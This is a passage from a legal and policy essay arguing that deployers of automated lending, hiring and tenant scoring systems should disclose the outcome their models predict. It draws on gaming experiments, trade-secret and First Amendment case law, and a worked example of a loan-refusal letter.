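Björkegren and colleagues (2026, online appendix) measured the typical gap between what the app paid people and what it would have paid with accurate information about them. The gap was $3.78 when participants knew only the target and $4.64 when they also knew the formula, so disclosing the formula widened it by about 23 per cent.

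People who knew only the target were bad at gaming it. High earners in the study tended to make more calls and send fewer texts. Participants who tried to look like high earners without seeing the formula made fewer calls and sent more texts on average, though that result could be due to chance. Across all the targets, 38.5 per cent of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the direction the app rewarded, compared with 75.4 per cent among people who saw the formula. Many of the estimates were imprecise, but the difference between the two conditions is large.

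The experiment didn't include a group that could earn the rewards without knowing the target, so it cannot show exactly how much disclosing the target affected the error. As a rough comparison, the researchers would have expected an error of $3.66 if participants had behaved as they did in weeks without such rewards. The actual error was $3.78, about 3 per cent higher, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

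### Designing a rule that survives disclosure

Björkegren and colleagues also tested a formula they had designed to withstand gaming. They first paid participants to change one behaviour at a time, to learn how hard each was to change. In their model, a person shifts a behaviour by roughly β/*c*, where β is what the formula pays for one more unit of the behaviour and *c* measures how quickly it gets harder to change further.

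The ordinary formula for income deducted 0.395 cents per text sent, and *c* for texts was only 0.035, so the model predicts that people would send about 11 fewer texts a week. The formula paid 0.625 cents per call, but *c* for calls was 0.48, so the model predicts only one or two more calls. The new formula reduced the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents, which lowers the predicted drop to about three texts.

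Gaming makes predictions worse mainly because some people are better at it than others. If everyone sent 11 fewer texts, the app could adjust for it. The researchers estimated that a participant at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it twice as easy to change her behaviour as one at the 10th. Across all the targets, the robust formulas had an error of $4.13 when participants could see them, about 9 per cent above the $3.78 for ordinary formulas that participants could not see.

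The researchers could also have predicted that loss without publishing anything. Using only the costs they had measured earlier, their model predicted a loss of 9.8 per cent. A deployer that claims disclosure would ruin its system could be asked for a similar estimate.

These exact figures may not carry over to lending. The formulas used at most three behaviours, the rewards were small, and participants had only a few weeks to learn. A borrower has more to gain and can take advice from people who have already succeeded, but she would find it harder to fake years of repayments than a week of text messages.

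### What happened when rules became public

Credit scores provide a much longer test, though without a comparison group. For many years, FICO has published the rough weights of the five categories in its score: 35 per cent for payment history, 30 per cent for amounts owed, 15 per cent for length of credit history, and 10 per cent each for new credit and the mix of credit types. American lenders still rely on the score, even though anyone can look up these weights and learn that it predicts serious late payment.

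People do look for tricks to raise their credit scores. An earlier version of the Kenyan study, *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), reports that a web search found more than 50,000 sites with the phrase "hack your credit score". But much of the usual advice is to pay on time and owe less, which lenders want people to do. The student borrowers who received emails about their FICO scores made fewer late payments.

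The best-known trick for raising a credit score exploited a detail of the formula. In the 2000s, companies sold people the right to be added as authorised users to strangers' credit cards, so that the strangers' good records would appear in the buyers' files. FICO changed its formula to give such arrangements less weight. People could not have thought of this trick just from knowing that the score predicted late payment.

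Detailed rules for public benefits have caused more trouble. Björkegren and colleagues describe a case in Colombia where local officials learned the formula that decided who could get help. The resulting manipulation was equivalent to 7 per cent of the national health and social security budget. In Indonesia, adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to under-report owning one by 16 per cent in a later survey, apparently to look poorer. They could guess the objective from the question without being told.

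### What secrecy costs

People still try to learn rules that are kept secret. Hardt and colleagues warn that outsiders can often work out a rule from the decisions it produces. In Germany, volunteers donated their credit records to OpenSCHUFA, a project that tried to reconstruct SCHUFA's secret credit score. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who spent months using 30 SIM cards to study an African phone lender, then took $30,000 from it in a day.

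Secrecy can also make a lender's decisions less accurate. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the "price of opacity" as

err(*f*, *f̂*) − err(*f*, *f*)

where err is the share of people whom the lender classifies wrongly, *f* is its real rule and *f̂* is what applicants believe the rule to be. The first term is the error rate when applicants respond to their guess, and the second is the rate when they know the rule. If the error rates are 12 and 9 per cent, secrecy costs the lender three percentage points of accuracy.

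Keeping the rule secret can harm good borrowers when a lender has prepared for gaming. Suppose the lender wants to accept everyone with a score of at least 640, but knows that applicants can easily add 20 points, so it sets the cut-off at 660. If it publishes the cut-off, a good borrower at 640 adds the 20 points and gets the loan. If it keeps the cut-off secret, she might ask her friends, conclude that 650 is enough and stop there. The lender then refuses her and everyone else who made the same mistake. Ghalme and colleagues prove that the lender would have accepted everyone affected in this way if they had known the rule, so secrecy harms those among them who would repay.

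Their experiments with loan request data found that secrecy could disproportionately harm people with few social connections, because they have fewer friends to learn from. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes related work in which people learn about a rule only from others like themselves, and differences in what they learn lead to unfair outcomes between groups.

The theory does not show that secrecy usually backfires. Ghalme and colleagues also found cases where secrecy reduced errors (a negative price of opacity), and their main results assume a lender that hides its rule but expects applicants to know it. Their argument also supports publishing the cut-off more than it supports publishing the target, since the borrower would not have known to aim for 660 just from knowing that the score predicts late payment.

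Raising the cut-off costs honest applicants money, whether or not the lender publishes it. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) measures this as the "social burden", the average minimum that qualified people must spend to be accepted. Suppose 20 per cent of the qualified applicants in one neighbourhood must each spend $40 to pass, and 50 per cent in a poorer neighbourhood must each spend $60. The burdens are then $8 and $30 per qualified applicant. If a stricter cut-off raises those shares to 40 and 70 per cent, the burdens rise to $16 and $42, and the gap between the neighbourhoods grows from $22 to $26. The paper proves that when adapting costs one group more, any change that improves the institution's results against gaming also widens this gap.

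For a lender that fears gaming, relying less on whatever people can fake is therefore better than secrecy or a higher cut-off. The robust formulas in Kenya took this approach.

### Job applicants who guess what AI wants

Job applicants already adapt to AI screening without being told its objectives. In *AI assessment changes human behavior* (2025), Jonas Goergen, Emanuel de Bellis and Anne-Kathrin Klesse report 12 studies with more than 13,000 participants. People who thought AI was assessing them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive or emotional, because they assumed AI valued analysis. An employer looking for a supervisor who gets on with people could lose good candidates this way. Telling applicants what the system is looking for might make their applications more honest.

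Applicants can also ask a language model for help. *How Strategic Agents Respond* (2025) simulates people who ask a language model how to divide their effort among the characteristics that affect a decision. Someone who knows only the target could ask which characteristics usually predict it, which would make her guesses better than those of the Kenyan participants. Disclosing a target may therefore be somewhat riskier now than suggested by the Kenyan results, which date from 2019 and early 2020.

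The ease of writing with language models has probably done more damage than disclosure. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert (2025) studied cover letters on a website for freelance work. Before language models, a letter tailored to the job was a sign of a capable and interested worker. They estimate that if letters lost all value as a signal, employers would hire the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. Opponents of disclosure predict this kind of harm, but here it happens because good letters have become easier to imitate, so employers who kept their criteria secret would still suffer it.

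### The legal dispute

In *The Algorithm Game*, the legal scholars Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky describe automated decisions as a contest in which people change their behaviour to get better results and institutions change their algorithms in response. They argue that laws, including transparency laws, affect who wins, with mixed results for accuracy, fairness, efficiency and personal freedom. For instance, a lender required to publish its factors might switch to characteristics that applicants cannot change, which would reduce gaming but leave refused applicants with no way to improve. In a later article, Bambauer and other colleagues add that people who can influence a score may feel pressure to monitor their own behaviour constantly.

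Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg replied in 2019 that institutions exaggerate the danger. They develop the argument in *Algorithmic Transparency as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026). Disclosure can seriously increase harmful gaming, they write, only if four conditions hold:

- the system measures what it is meant to measure imperfectly enough to leave room for gaming;
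- the disclosure concerns characteristics that people can change;
- the change is worth its cost to them;
- the change does not also make them more deserving of a favourable decision.

They illustrate this with a charity that wants to hire people devoted to community service. The charity can safely publish a criterion of five years of volunteering at ten hours a week, because hardly anyone without that devotion would do so much unpaid work for the chance of a job. If it looks for only a single ten-hour stint, many people will fake their devotion, but that criterion was already a poor one before the charity published it.

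Cofone and Strandburg add that the choice of outcome variable is "entirely in the decision-maker's hands and thus impossible to game". Applicants indeed can't change what a lender chooses to predict. But knowing the choice can still show people what to change, as it could for the hospital doctor, so the same four conditions apply to an outcome variable as to anything else.

They also worry too little about gaming in systems that make many mistakes. They argue that it hardly matters there, because someone who gets past a bad rule may well be a person it should have accepted. But undeserving people may try harder to get past the rule than deserving ones, since a borrower who never plans to repay has much more to gain from a loan than one who does.

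Their main practical proposal is still sound for objectives. They would require an institution to justify its fear of gaming, and would let a regulator see details that are too risky to publish. Only the institution knows which of its measures people could fake, and the Kenyan researchers have shown that it can estimate the damage in advance. Without this requirement, a company could cite gaming to avoid disclosing an objective that is merely embarrassing.

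### A test for each layer

A drafter can apply the four conditions by asking what an applicant could do the day after reading the disclosure. If she could easily change something the system measures and improve her chances without becoming a better borrower, employee or tenant, the deployer has a reason to withhold that detail. But the deployer should first have to explain why it cannot verify the measure or use a better one.

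| What the deployer would disclose | What a reader could do with it | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| Its own goal, such as lower losses | Almost nothing | Disclose |
| A target that matches the goal, such as repayment | Guess at the factors, often wrongly | Disclose |
| A target that people can produce cheaply, such as the cost of care | Produce it | Disclose, but verify or replace the target |
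| A cut-off for predicted risk | Little, without the weights or unlimited attempts | Disclose after the decision |
| A cut-off for one fact, such as income | Misreport the fact | Disclose, and check the fact |
| Instructions to a language model | Reword an application | Disclose after the decision, and check the claims |
| Exact factor weights | Find the cheapest change | Give them to the regulator, and the principal reasons to the applicant |
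| The signs that a fraud check looks for | Avoid them | Give them to the regulator only |

Disclosing only after the decision reduces the risk of gaming but does not remove it, because refused applicants can reapply or tell others what they learned. For a cut-off, the remaining risk is usually worth accepting so that an applicant can check whether the lender applied its own rule to her.

Fraud checks deserve different treatment because the rewards for gaming them are much larger. An honest applicant gains $500 from the loan, so a $40 trick is worth trying only if it has at least an 8 per cent chance of working. For someone who intends to disappear with the $10,000, the threshold is 0.4 per cent. Fraudsters can also often change whatever gives them away. Cofone and Strandburg compare this to a criminal gang's hideout. Anyone who goes in is almost certainly a member, but the gang will move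 as soon as it learns that the police are watching.

Even then, a lender can usually admit that it checks for fraud, since fraudsters already assume it does. It needs to hide only which signs it looks for and how many trigger a refusal. A legislature should define the exemption narrowly, or a landlord could label its whole tenant score "fraud prevention" and disclose nothing.

An honest applicant whose payslip looks forged needs a way to show that it is genuine. The lender can tell her that it could not verify her income and ask for another document, without revealing why it suspected a forgery. Regulation B's sample refusal form already lists "unable to verify income" as a reason.

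## Trade secrets and compelled speech

A lender that cannot show that applicants would game a disclosed objective may still object that competitors would copy it. In the United States, it may also argue that the government has no right to make it say anything about its models. Both kinds of objection have defeated other disclosure laws. They are fairly weak against a requirement to state in one sentence what a score predicts, but either could defeat a rule that demands too much detail or dictates the wrong words.

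### What counts as a trade secret

Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and if it has economic value because others who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Nearly every state has a similar law, and the EU directive's test is much the same. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft relies on a looser state definition, which covers business information that is "secret and of value" as long as the owner has tried to limit who sees it.

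A deployer's ordinary goal, such as a lender's goal of reducing losses, fails all these tests because everybody already knows about it. An unusual goal might pass, because courts sometimes protect confidential business plans. Suppose a lender looks for borrowers who will pay high rates without shopping around. It could argue that rivals would copy the plan, but much of the plan's value comes from borrowers not knowing about it. The federal definition is loose enough for the lender to claim that this value counts too, because borrowers who knew about the plan could save money by going elsewhere. Courts usually look for an advantage over competitors, though, and a judge should be reluctant to protect a goal that is valuable mainly because customers don't know about it.

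A standard target variable, such as falling 90 days behind within two years, is also common knowledge among credit analysts. Companies often describe less common targets to investors and buyers. Upstart, an online lending platform, told investors in its 2020 prospectus that it had separate models for predicting default, early repayment and fraud, and for optimising fees. A company that has told investors it predicts early repayment can hardly claim that this fact is too secret to tell a refused applicant. A lender that had kept a new target secret would have a better claim, but a rival that learned the target would still need the data and the work to build a model.

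A reward formula is harder to classify. The general form, a weighted sum like Douyin's, appears in textbooks. The values a company gives to each predicted action could be a trade secret because they reflect what it has learned about its business. Yet Twitter published its values in 2023, along with much of its recommendation software. A predicted "like" added 0.5 to a post's score, a predicted reply added 13.5, and a predicted report for abuse subtracted 369, so one predicted report offset 738 predicted likes. Twitter could change these values at any time, so publishing them probably did the company less harm.

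Model weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside a trained model, have the strongest claim to trade secret protection. They are expensive to produce, and a rival that obtained them could run the model immediately. They almost certainly qualify unless the developer has released them, as some do. Disclosing them also would not help a refused applicant.

A lender's exact cut-off, from which rivals could learn how much risk it accepts, and an employer's instructions to a language model fall between these extremes. A page of instructions that an employer refined over months of testing might qualify as a trade secret, but an instruction like "Prefer people with steady employment" would not.

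### Working out a model from its scores

The most specific industry objection comes from the US Chamber of Commerce, which warned that people could reverse-engineer a model from its scores. The Chamber's Jordan Crenshaw asked Colorado to let deployers disclose the categories of data behind a score but withhold the score itself.

For a simple model, the danger is real. Take the lender whose formula for predicted risk, *p*, used *a* (1 for a new job, 0 otherwise) and *b* (card balances in thousands of euros). The formula can be rearranged as

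ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −3.6 + 0.7*a* + 0.2*b*

A competitor that didn't know the three numbers on the right could recover them from three applicants who shared their data and their scores:

| Applicant | New job (*a*) | Card balances (*b*) | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 | 2.7% |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 5.2% |
| Third | 0 | 5 | 6.9% |

The first score gives about −3.6, the difference between the first two gives about 0.7, and the third gives about 0.2. A model of this kind with *k* factors takes *k* + 1 scores to recover. Florian Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated such attacks on commercial machine-learning services in 2016. The law would usually let the competitor keep what it found, because reverse engineering is a proper means of discovering a secret.

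To reconstruct a model with hundreds of interacting factors, the competitor would need far more scores, as well as accurate data on every applicant who supplied a score. One person who learns her own score can't reconstruct the model. The Chamber's point is therefore a better argument for limiting bulk requests than for refusing individual ones.

The risk that a competitor could recover the formula from the scores does not support withholding the target. Someone who learns only that *p* is the probability of late payment has no equations from which to work out the formula, and a competitor with the scores could recover it without knowing what it predicts.

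### Secret scores in court

Courts have dealt with secret scoring mainly in cases against public bodies. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged a six-year prison sentence because the judge had considered a score from COMPAS, commercial software that estimates the risk that someone will reoffend. Its maker, Northpointe, treated its method of weighing the factors as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the information about himself that went into the score and that the judge had other grounds for it.

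But the court required future reports containing these scores to include warnings to judges about the scores' limits. One warning was that Northpointe had used its trade-secret claim to keep the weights from defendants. Another was that the company had developed COMPAS to help the prison service decide on treatment, supervision and parole, not to help judges choose sentences. The second warning is close to a statement of objectives, and the court could require it without making Northpointe reveal the weights.

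The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argued in 2018 that companies were using trade secret claims to withhold information from criminal defendants, and that courts should not recognise any special privilege for trade secrets. Judges can already order a defendant's lawyers and experts to keep what they see confidential. One of her examples was Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner whom the parole board turned down after COMPAS rated him a high risk. He found a mistake in one of the answers about him but could not show how much it had affected his score. Knowing what COMPAS predicted did not help him show this, which is another reason to treat a statement of objectives as an addition to individual reasons.

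In the Houston teachers' case, the judge did not order the software company to reveal its equations. He wrote that if a public agency makes important decisions with a secret algorithm that violates due process, the right remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The school district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

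That remedy lets a company keep its secret but stops a public agency from acting on it. It's a good remedy for secret weights, but it relies on the constitutional right to a fair procedure, which doesn't bind private lenders and employers. The target wasn't secret in either case. Loomis knew that COMPAS predicted reoffending, and the teachers knew that their ratings came from growth in pupils' test scores.

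### xAI's challenge to California

California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post a summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including how the datasets "further the intended purpose" of the system. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law in December 2025. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that xAI called the law "a trade secrets-destroying disclosure regime" that would give competitors a roadmap. The company argued that California was taking its property without compensation, compelling it to speak, and using terms too vague to follow.

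On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training-transparency law while xAI's case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. A company that wants to keep an objective secret should expect the same response if it describes the harm only in general terms. It would have to identify the secret and explain what a competitor could do with it.

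xAI asked the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit to reverse the decision on 18 November. According to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, the court had not published a ruling by 28 November.

The property claim could succeed against a broader law. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets are property, and that the government may have to pay for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential. Monsanto had no such claim over data it submitted when the law already allowed disclosure. In 2002, a federal appeals court stopped Massachusetts from making tobacco companies reveal the ingredients of each brand, because the state could then have published them. LawAI, an AI law research institute, describes trade secret exemptions as a "safety valve" that can reduce the risk of such claims.

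### What Colorado and California let companies withhold

Both states include that exception in their rules on automated decisions. Colorado's statute does not require a deployer to disclose a trade secret or anything that another law protects. Under the August draft, a deployer that withholds information on these grounds must tell the affected person that it has done so.

This duty is useful because a renter otherwise cannot tell whether a landlord has disclosed everything. If she knows that something is missing, she can complain to the attorney general. But the draft does not require the landlord to describe what it withheld or explain why. The landlord could apparently comply by writing "We have withheld some information as permitted by law," which could become another stock phrase.

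The draft demands more from developers. A developer that withholds required information from a deployer must cite its legal authority for doing so. If the information is a trade secret, the developer must still meet the requirement without revealing it. A landlord is therefore entitled to a better account of what its software supplier is withholding than a renter can demand from the landlord. The department could fix this by applying the developers' rule to deployers. Deployers should check whether the adopted rules kept these clauses.

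California's regulations let a business omit trade secrets from both its pre-use notice and its answer to an access request. The business can also omit details that would weaken its defences against fraud or security threats. A person who reads a pre-use notice may be unable to tell that anything is missing.

Neither exemption should excuse a business from naming an ordinary target. If a software supplier advertises a score to landlords as a prediction of property damage, the score's target is not secret, and a landlord cannot properly withhold it from a renter. In practice, though, a claim of secrecy might go unchecked. The person who receives the notice can't judge the claim without knowing the secret, and the company has little reason to limit what it claims.

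### How courts review compelled statements

The US First Amendment limits laws that compel speech as well as laws that restrict it. Courts normally apply their strictest test to compelled speech, and few laws survive it. Commercial speech gets less protection. Under *Central Hudson* (1980), the state must show that a restriction on it directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary.

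*Zauderer* (1985) set an easier test for some disclosures. An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court ruled that Ohio could require him to mention court costs. A state may compel "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about the terms on which a business offers its services, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and isn't unjustified or unduly burdensome.

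It is unclear how far *Zauderer* applies outside misleading advertising. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) quotes at length from the decision in xAI's California case. Judge Bernal was inclined to think that the summaries required by the law were factual and uncontroversial, but he thought *Central Hudson* was the better test because the law did not correct a misleading advertisement. He found that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing" but had not shown that it was likely to.

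Much of his reasoning would support requiring a statement of objectives. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use information about datasets to evaluate a model. Most people would find a target variable easier to use than a list of datasets. He also accepted that a disclosure can count as commercial speech without proposing a sale, if it informs people about an actual or potential transaction. A refusal letter seems to do that.

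But he noted that "consumer curiosity" alone is generally not a substantial interest. A legislature would do better to rely on people's need to contest decisions and to have evidence that the disclosure helps them do so. Under *Central Hudson*, the lack of experiments on disclosing only the objective could become a legal weakness.

The Knight Institute's brief in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) urges the Ninth Circuit to use a relaxed test for laws that provide accurate information about commercial products. The institute, which is based at Columbia University, took California's side even though its purpose is to defend free speech.

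### New York's pricing notice

New York has gone further than California by dictating the exact words of the disclosure. Its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act, passed in 2025, applies to businesses that use a customer's personal data to set her price by algorithm. The required notice reads, "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA" (Volokh, 2025, *N.Y. Federal Court Upholds "Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act"*).

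The National Retail Federation, a trade group, sued before the law took effect. It argued that the state was compelling shops to express a misleading message, according to Mass Market Retailers' *Court dismisses NRF challenge to algorithmic pricing disclosure*. On 8 October 2025, Judge Jed Rakoff applied *Zauderer* and dismissed the case. Stempel reported for Reuters that Rakoff found no plausible claim that the law violated the retailers' right to free speech.

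The retailers appealed that month. The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business group, calls the notice a "large and ominous disclaimer" in its *National Retail Federation v. James* (2026) and argues that New York never showed that the prices did any harm. EPIC (2026) filed a brief on the other side. The appeal still appears to be pending. Meanwhile, New York politicians have moved from requiring disclosure of the practice to banning it. A bill to ban it went to the governor in June 2026, and Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* reports that the City Council approved its own ban in November.

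The retailers' complaint is partly fair. A shop that uses purchase histories only to offer discounts has to display the same sentence as one that uses them to find the highest price each customer will pay. The sentence is true of both, but it doesn't state the objective, and many customers will assume the worst. "We use your purchase history to predict which discount will bring you back" would be less ominous and more informative. A duty to state the objective may therefore be easier to defend than New York's notice, because it lets each business distinguish itself.

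### Other recent free-speech rulings

The Second Circuit, which will decide the retailers' appeal, struck down a different disclosure law in August 2026. New York City had required delivery apps to give restaurants their customers' names, addresses and orders. Reuters' *NYC law on sharing food delivery apps’ data unconstitutional* (2026) reports that the judges objected because the apps had to disclose information about their customers, not simply about their own services. The judges also thought the city could have asked customers to opt in. A lender that tells an applicant what its model predicts is describing its own service and reveals nothing about anyone else.

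The Ninth Circuit may have drawn a similar line on 9 November in a case about climate reporting. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that California can require companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and purchased energy. The court temporarily blocked requirements to report other indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk. The first set of figures is closer to a target variable, which a company knows from its own records. Estimating future risk involves more judgment.

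In September 2026, however, Judge Valerie Caproni temporarily blocked part of a New York law on rent-setting software. She treated the software's recommended rents as commercial speech, though she called the decision a "close call" (Devlin, 2026, *A Recent SDNY Decision Sets Up a First Amendment Test*). A developer could try to extend this reasoning to tenant scores. But the rent law made it illegal for landlords to act on certain recommendations, whereas requiring a developer to state its system's objectives would not restrict what it recommends.

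xAI's other lawsuit, against Colorado, has not produced a ruling on free speech. xAI filed it in April 2026 against the state's 2024 AI law, and the federal government moved to join. Levi and Ghaemmaghami, in *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act*, note that this was the first time federal authorities had joined a suit against a state AI law. The 2024 law required companies to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which President Trump's administration considers a mandate to take race and sex into account. The replacement drops those duties. A future challenger would have to attack the notices themselves, and they resemble long-established credit notices.

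### Whether an objective is a fact

The statement "This system is trained to predict whether a borrower will fall 90 days behind within two years" is factual in *Zauderer*'s sense. A regulator can check it against the training data, and people can agree that it is true even if they disagree about whether the lender should use the system. Some borrowers will dislike the statement, but that alone does not make it controversial.

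The wording of a disclosure can determine whether it states a fact or an opinion. "This system predicts whether you will be a good employee" expresses an opinion about what makes a good employee. If the developer trained the system on who stayed for two years, "This system predicts whether you would stay for two years" states a fact. A statute should therefore require disclosure of the measured outcome, which is also what the applicant needs to know.

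A deployer's goal is harder to treat as a fact, because people within an organization may want different things. A bank's risk department may want fewer defaults, its sales department more customers, and its chief executive a higher share price. Courts regularly decide what people intended, and an English judge observed in 1885 that the state of a man's mind is as much a fact as the state of his digestion, but a law requiring a bank to state its "true motive" would ask for something nobody could easily verify. It might also force the bank to accept an unflattering description of itself.

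Federal appeals courts have rejected some disclosure requirements as compelled speech. In 2015, one court reaffirmed that the government could not make companies report that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'", a phrase about minerals that fund war in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. The judges thought this made companies confess to moral responsibility for the war. In 2024, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California law that required social media companies to report whether and how they defined hate speech and extremism, because the reports would have revealed the companies' opinions on contested subjects.

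A drafter can avoid most of this difficulty by asking how a lender uses the score instead of asking about its motive. "We use the score to refuse applicants whose expected losses are too high" describes what the lender does and can be checked against its written credit policy. A lender that looks for profitable borrowers would have to write that it uses the score to choose applicants who will bring in more interest. The applicant learns as much as she would from a statement of motive, without the lender having to make one.

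The statute should also specify what the disclosure sentence must contain but let the deployer choose the wording, which avoids the misleading uniformity of New York's notice. Because that freedom leaves room for vagueness, the statute needs both the content requirements and penalties for false statements. The free-speech objection largely disappears when the deployer is a public agency, because a state legislature can generally tell its own agencies what to say.

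### Settling disputes over secrecy

Legislatures have three main ways of reconciling disclosure with secrecy.

Disclosure rules can require a summary for the affected person and the full file for a regulator. The EU's AI Act does something like this, and a Colorado General Assembly bill would have let the attorney general demand a developer's documentation within 90 days. The bill exempted the documents from the state's open-records law and let the developer mark its trade secrets. Tschider (2021), in *Beyond the "Black Box"*, proposes a broader version. She argues that complex models suit trade secrecy because even their creators cannot easily explain them. She wants developers instead to deposit details of their training, processes and systems in a register modelled on the patent system, and outsiders to test the models by observing how they behave. She lists the design of a system's task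 and goal, separately from the algorithm, among the human choices that affect its safety.

Disclosing information to a regulator instead of the applicant works well for weights and fraud signals. It depends on the regulator reading the files carefully, but New York City's department missed most of the potential problems in the hiring audits it checked. Legislators may also put the target variable in the regulator's file because it sounds technical, so that the applicant is told only that the system is "assessing creditworthiness".

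Alternatively, a court or authority can review the disputed information in private and decide how much the person may see, as the Court of Justice required in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. American judges do something similar when they let only lawyers and experts see a document. Private review is the most precise method, because the judge weighs a particular secret against a particular person's need for it. It is also by far the slowest, and someone has to bring a case first. If it were applied to target variables, courts or authorities would have to answer the same simple question for every lender.

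The third option is to declare that some facts are never secret, which lawmakers often do implicitly. American food companies must list their ingredients but need not disclose the quantities, and lenders must give their principal reasons for a refusal even if those reasons would interest a rival. The EU's trade-secrets directive allows such rules because it does not override laws that require disclosure in the public interest. In Colorado, the legislature would have to act, because the trade-secret exemption is in the statute and the attorney general cannot remove it by regulation.

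The target variable and the deployer's use of it belong in this third group. They are rarely secret, they fit in a sentence, and the person cannot question the choice of target without them. The other methods can deal with the rest. A statute might provide:

> A deployer may not withhold as a trade secret the outcome the system predicts, the period the prediction covers, or how the deployer uses the prediction. If it withholds any other required detail, it must tell the affected person what kind of detail it has withheld and on what legal ground, describe the detail as fully as it can without revealing the secret, and give the complete detail to the regulator on request.

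The first sentence would occasionally expose a target that really was secret, and its owner might sue for compensation. The state's position would be stronger if the duty covered only systems that deployers use after a future date. A company would then know the rule before it acted, as Monsanto did when it submitted its later data, and could choose a target it was willing to disclose. Any compensation would probably be small, because a competitor that learned the target would still have to build the model.

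## Writing the notice: a refused loan worked through

A refusal letter can give accurate reasons and useful advice and still mislead the applicant about why the lender refused her. The following invented case shows how that happens and what wording would prevent it.

A woman applies to an online lender for $10,000. If she repays, the lender earns $900 after costs. If she defaults, which the lender counts as falling 90 days behind within two years, it loses $6,000 on average. For a borrower with a default risk of *p*, the lender's expected gain in dollars is therefore

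(1 − *p*) × 900 − *p* × 6,000 = 900 − 6,900*p*

The lender breaks even at a default risk of 900/6,900, or about 13 per cent. Its model estimates this applicant's risk at 9 per cent, so the expected gain from lending to her is 900 − (0.09 × 6,900) = $279. Out of 100 borrowers like her, 91 would bring in $81,900 and nine would cost $54,000, leaving $27,900.

The lender refuses her anyway because it has promised the investors who fund it not to make any loan with a predicted risk above 8 per cent.

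That promise may still make the lender money, even though it rules out profitable loans. Suppose 1,000 applicants a year have a risk between the cap and the break-even point, averaging 10 per cent. Refusing them costs the lender an expected $210 each, or $210,000 a year. If the promise lets it borrow $50 million at half a percentage point less, it saves $250,000 a year, which is $40,000 more than it loses.

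### Four versions of her letter

Say the lender's model is the small formula from the European example, with card balances now in thousands of dollars:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = −3.6 + 0.7*a* + 0.2*b*

The applicant has been in her job for less than a year, so *a* is 1. She owes $2,900 on her cards, so *b* is 2.9, and *p* comes to 9 per cent. Leaving out the credit bureau's details and the other items that the law requires, a letter with only the principal reasons might read:

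> We are unable to approve your application for a $10,000 loan. The principal reasons are your length of employment and your card balances.

The applicant will probably conclude that the lender expected to lose money on her. The sample letter for scored applications in CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* would add that the points come from "analyses of repayment histories of large numbers of customers". But a lender looking for customers who won't repay early would analyse the same histories, so this explanation doesn't identify the target variable.

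The lender could add the change that would have altered the result:

> If your card balances had been $2,200 instead of $2,900, we would have approved your application.

This is the most practical sentence so far, because she now knows that paying off $700 would have been enough. But the $2,200 figure depends on the cap, which the letter doesn't mention. If the lender had set its cut-off at the break-even point, she could have owed $5,000 and still got the loan. The lender's promise to its investors therefore also caused the refusal, but the letter gives only the $700 of card debt as the reason.

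The advice may also go out of date. If the lender adopts a 6 per cent cap while she is paying off her cards, she will have to get her balances down to about $700. Barocas and colleagues discuss a proposal that the law should treat such advice as a promise, so that an applicant who follows it gets the loan even if the model has since changed. They also warn that the lender chooses which change to mention, and may choose one that serves its own interests. Here it could instead have told her to wait until she had been in her job for a year, which would have cut her predicted risk to about 5 per cent.

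Next, the lender could add a generic purpose:

> We use an automated system to assess applications.

She learns that the system is automated, but nothing about what it assesses applications for. Compare the full statement of objectives, which would replace that sentence:

> Our system predicts how likely a borrower is to fall 90 days behind within two years. It put your risk at 9 per cent. We refuse anyone above 8 per cent because we have promised our investors not to make riskier loans. That limit is stricter than we need to avoid losing money on a loan like yours.

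Only this version explains why the lender refused a profitable loan. The first sentence gives the target variable, the second and third give the applicant's result and the cut-off, and the third also gives the deployer goal. The lender would probably resist the last sentence most, but without it the applicant would know about the promise and might still assume that a loan with a 9 per cent risk was unprofitable. That sentence can leave out the 13 per cent figure, from which a competitor could learn something about the lender's margins.

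### What she could do with the full statement

An appeal would probably fail, because the lender's data are correct, it applied its own rule properly, and nothing in this example makes the cap unlawful. The statement is more useful to her in deciding what to do next, because a lender with similar costs and no such promise might approve her today. The letter that gave only the reasons could have put her off applying anywhere.

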